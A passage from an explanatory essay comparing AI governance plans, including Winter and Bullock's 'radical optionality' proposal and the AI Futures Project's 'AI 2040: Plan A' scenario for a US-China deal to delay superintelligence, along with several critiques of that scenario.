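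The answer therefore depends on whose forecast one accepts. The AI Futures Project's highest November estimate was a 65 per cent chance of AI that beats top experts before 2028. That is almost at the two-thirds limit even without counting the following years, so someone who accepts it should drop many five-year projects that someone who shares Ord's range should keep. A funder who is unsure can support both five-year projects and shorter ones, but a researcher choosing a career cannot spread the risk so easily.

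### Keeping options open

Governments can also invest in being able to choose later. Winter and Bullock, of the research institute LawAI, call their version "radical optionality". They think governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while quickly building the ability to regulate well.

The case for building government institutions early rests on four assumptions. Transformative AI could arrive within ten years. Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. A technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight. And governments need years to build the necessary institutions, so they can't wait until the need is obvious.

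One set of proposals would have companies publish their safety policies and report more sensitive information to governments. Independent auditors would check whether companies follow their own policies, and the law would protect employees who report serious dangers. Governments would also test models themselves and practise sharing secret information with allies. These measures would cost AI companies little, so taxpayers would bear most of the expense.

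The proposal is radical in how much Winter and Bullock would spend on it. They argue that even a measure with a 95 per cent chance of being useless is worth its cost, because so much depends on the transition. But this argument would justify too many measures. A government could think of hundreds with a 5 per cent chance of helping, and it doesn't have enough skilled officials to carry them all out, whatever its budget.

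Winter and Bullock argue against imposing strict rules immediately, because attempts to regulate poorly understood technologies have often failed and a slowdown in democracies might not prevent a disaster if research continues in authoritarian states. In their view, people who want stricter rules should still support the measures the two propose, because an international ban has no realistic chance in the near future.

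But delay can remove options. If AI research accelerates as fast as the AI Futures Project expects, the chance to slow it safely could disappear before the new institutions are ready. Political limits have also shifted since Winter and Bullock wrote in April 2026. By that autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed their employees' call for a way to slow development. A government that follows the proposal therefore needs signposts to show when preparation is no longer enough.

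### A scenario to aim for

The plans discussed so far are meant to work in many futures. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which Kokotajlo and his colleagues instead describe one future in detail and recommend that people try to bring it about. In that future, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it by ten years.

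Kokotajlo told Lawfare that many ambitious plans fall apart once someone works through how they would be carried out, a test he calls "scenario scrutiny". The story assumes that the American government chooses wisely, but its authors tried to make other countries behave as they realistically would. The main steps are:

1. AI dominates the American election of 2028. The winner proposes joint regulation to China, which accepts partly because it is behind.
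2. The two governments take control of the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones. The team estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent.
3. The chips go to data centres that both countries can inspect. Companies have to publish how they train AI and what their research finds, which helps companies in other countries catch up.
4. If the deal collapses, the countries destroy the data centres built since it began, so that nobody can use them to race ahead.
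5. In the mid-2030s the countries pause at AI that outperforms top human experts. Only 8 per cent of Americans still have paid jobs by 2036–37, and a citizens' dividend supports the rest.
6. Researchers use this AI to work on safety. Superintelligence follows in 2040, but the pause can continue if they have not solved the problem.

The scenario also sets out alternatives in which the United States could race ahead, slow down by a few months while keeping its lead, or sabotage China's programme to gain time, or the two countries could agree to shut development down entirely. Kokotajlo's team fears such an agreement would not last. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the scenario's text, gives reasons to finish within a decade or two: arms control treaties tend to break down, a country might secretly use the 1.5 per cent of chips that inspectors missed,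 and better technology will eventually let small laboratories train dangerous AI.

The team thinks Plan A, or something like it, has a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that even if it happened, the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15 per cent. He recommends Plan A because he thinks every alternative is worse.

Tom Davidson, who built the takeoff model, thinks the delay could make a later failure more dangerous. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, he says computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040 while the deal held back progress in software. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, one that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Kokotajlo's rougher estimate, a threefold speed-up for each tenfold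 increase, gives about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040. Destroying the new data centres is meant to prevent this, but it works only if both governments are willing to do it in a crisis.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the scenario it reviews has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising but risky training method, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree to ban it. The reviewer doubts that either country would give its rival so much power over its economy if disputes were settled this way. Experts might argue for months about whether an AI project had become dangerous, whereas a nuclear launch shows up on radar. The reviewer also fears that governments could use the inspection equipment to read what people ask AI.

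One of the scenario's authors replied that even a loosely structured deal would be better than the current race, and that surveillance could be worse under most of the alternatives. That is a good enough answer for a reader choosing among the five plans, but it is less help to a president deciding whether to sign, because the missing procedure could make the deal fail.

Séb Krier, who used to work for the British government, objects to scenario stories like Plan A. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes his complaint that they mix what will happen with what should happen, and that their detail makes them seem more coherent than they are. He prefers government strategies that leave more options open, and thinks societies should continue to learn by trial and error. The response concedes that Plan A could have separated forecast from recommendation better, but argues that the plan would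 give people ten more years for trial and error, during which everyone could see the results.

Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who finds the whole account implausible because he doesn't believe superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. Nate Soares thinks the danger is greater than Kokotajlo does. He doubts that Plan A would work as written, but hopes that attempting it would persuade leaders to shut down AI development.

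Writing the scenario exposed a weakness in the plan. Almost nothing important happens in the story until the deal with China, and Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, since China would be more likely to join a system that already worked. Governments could also adopt parts of the plan without the rest. A METR researcher, writing in Planned Obsolescence, calls full research transparency "a very tall order" because companies would have to give up extremely valuable secrets. The researcher expects outside auditors with better access could provide much of the benefit.

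Equipment for checking what a data centre is doing would take another one or two years to develop. A government that funds it now could use it to enforce its own laws even if China never signs a deal. If the government waits for a deal in 2029, inspectors might have nothing reliable to install until 2031, a year after the scenario's forecast date for superintelligence without a deal.
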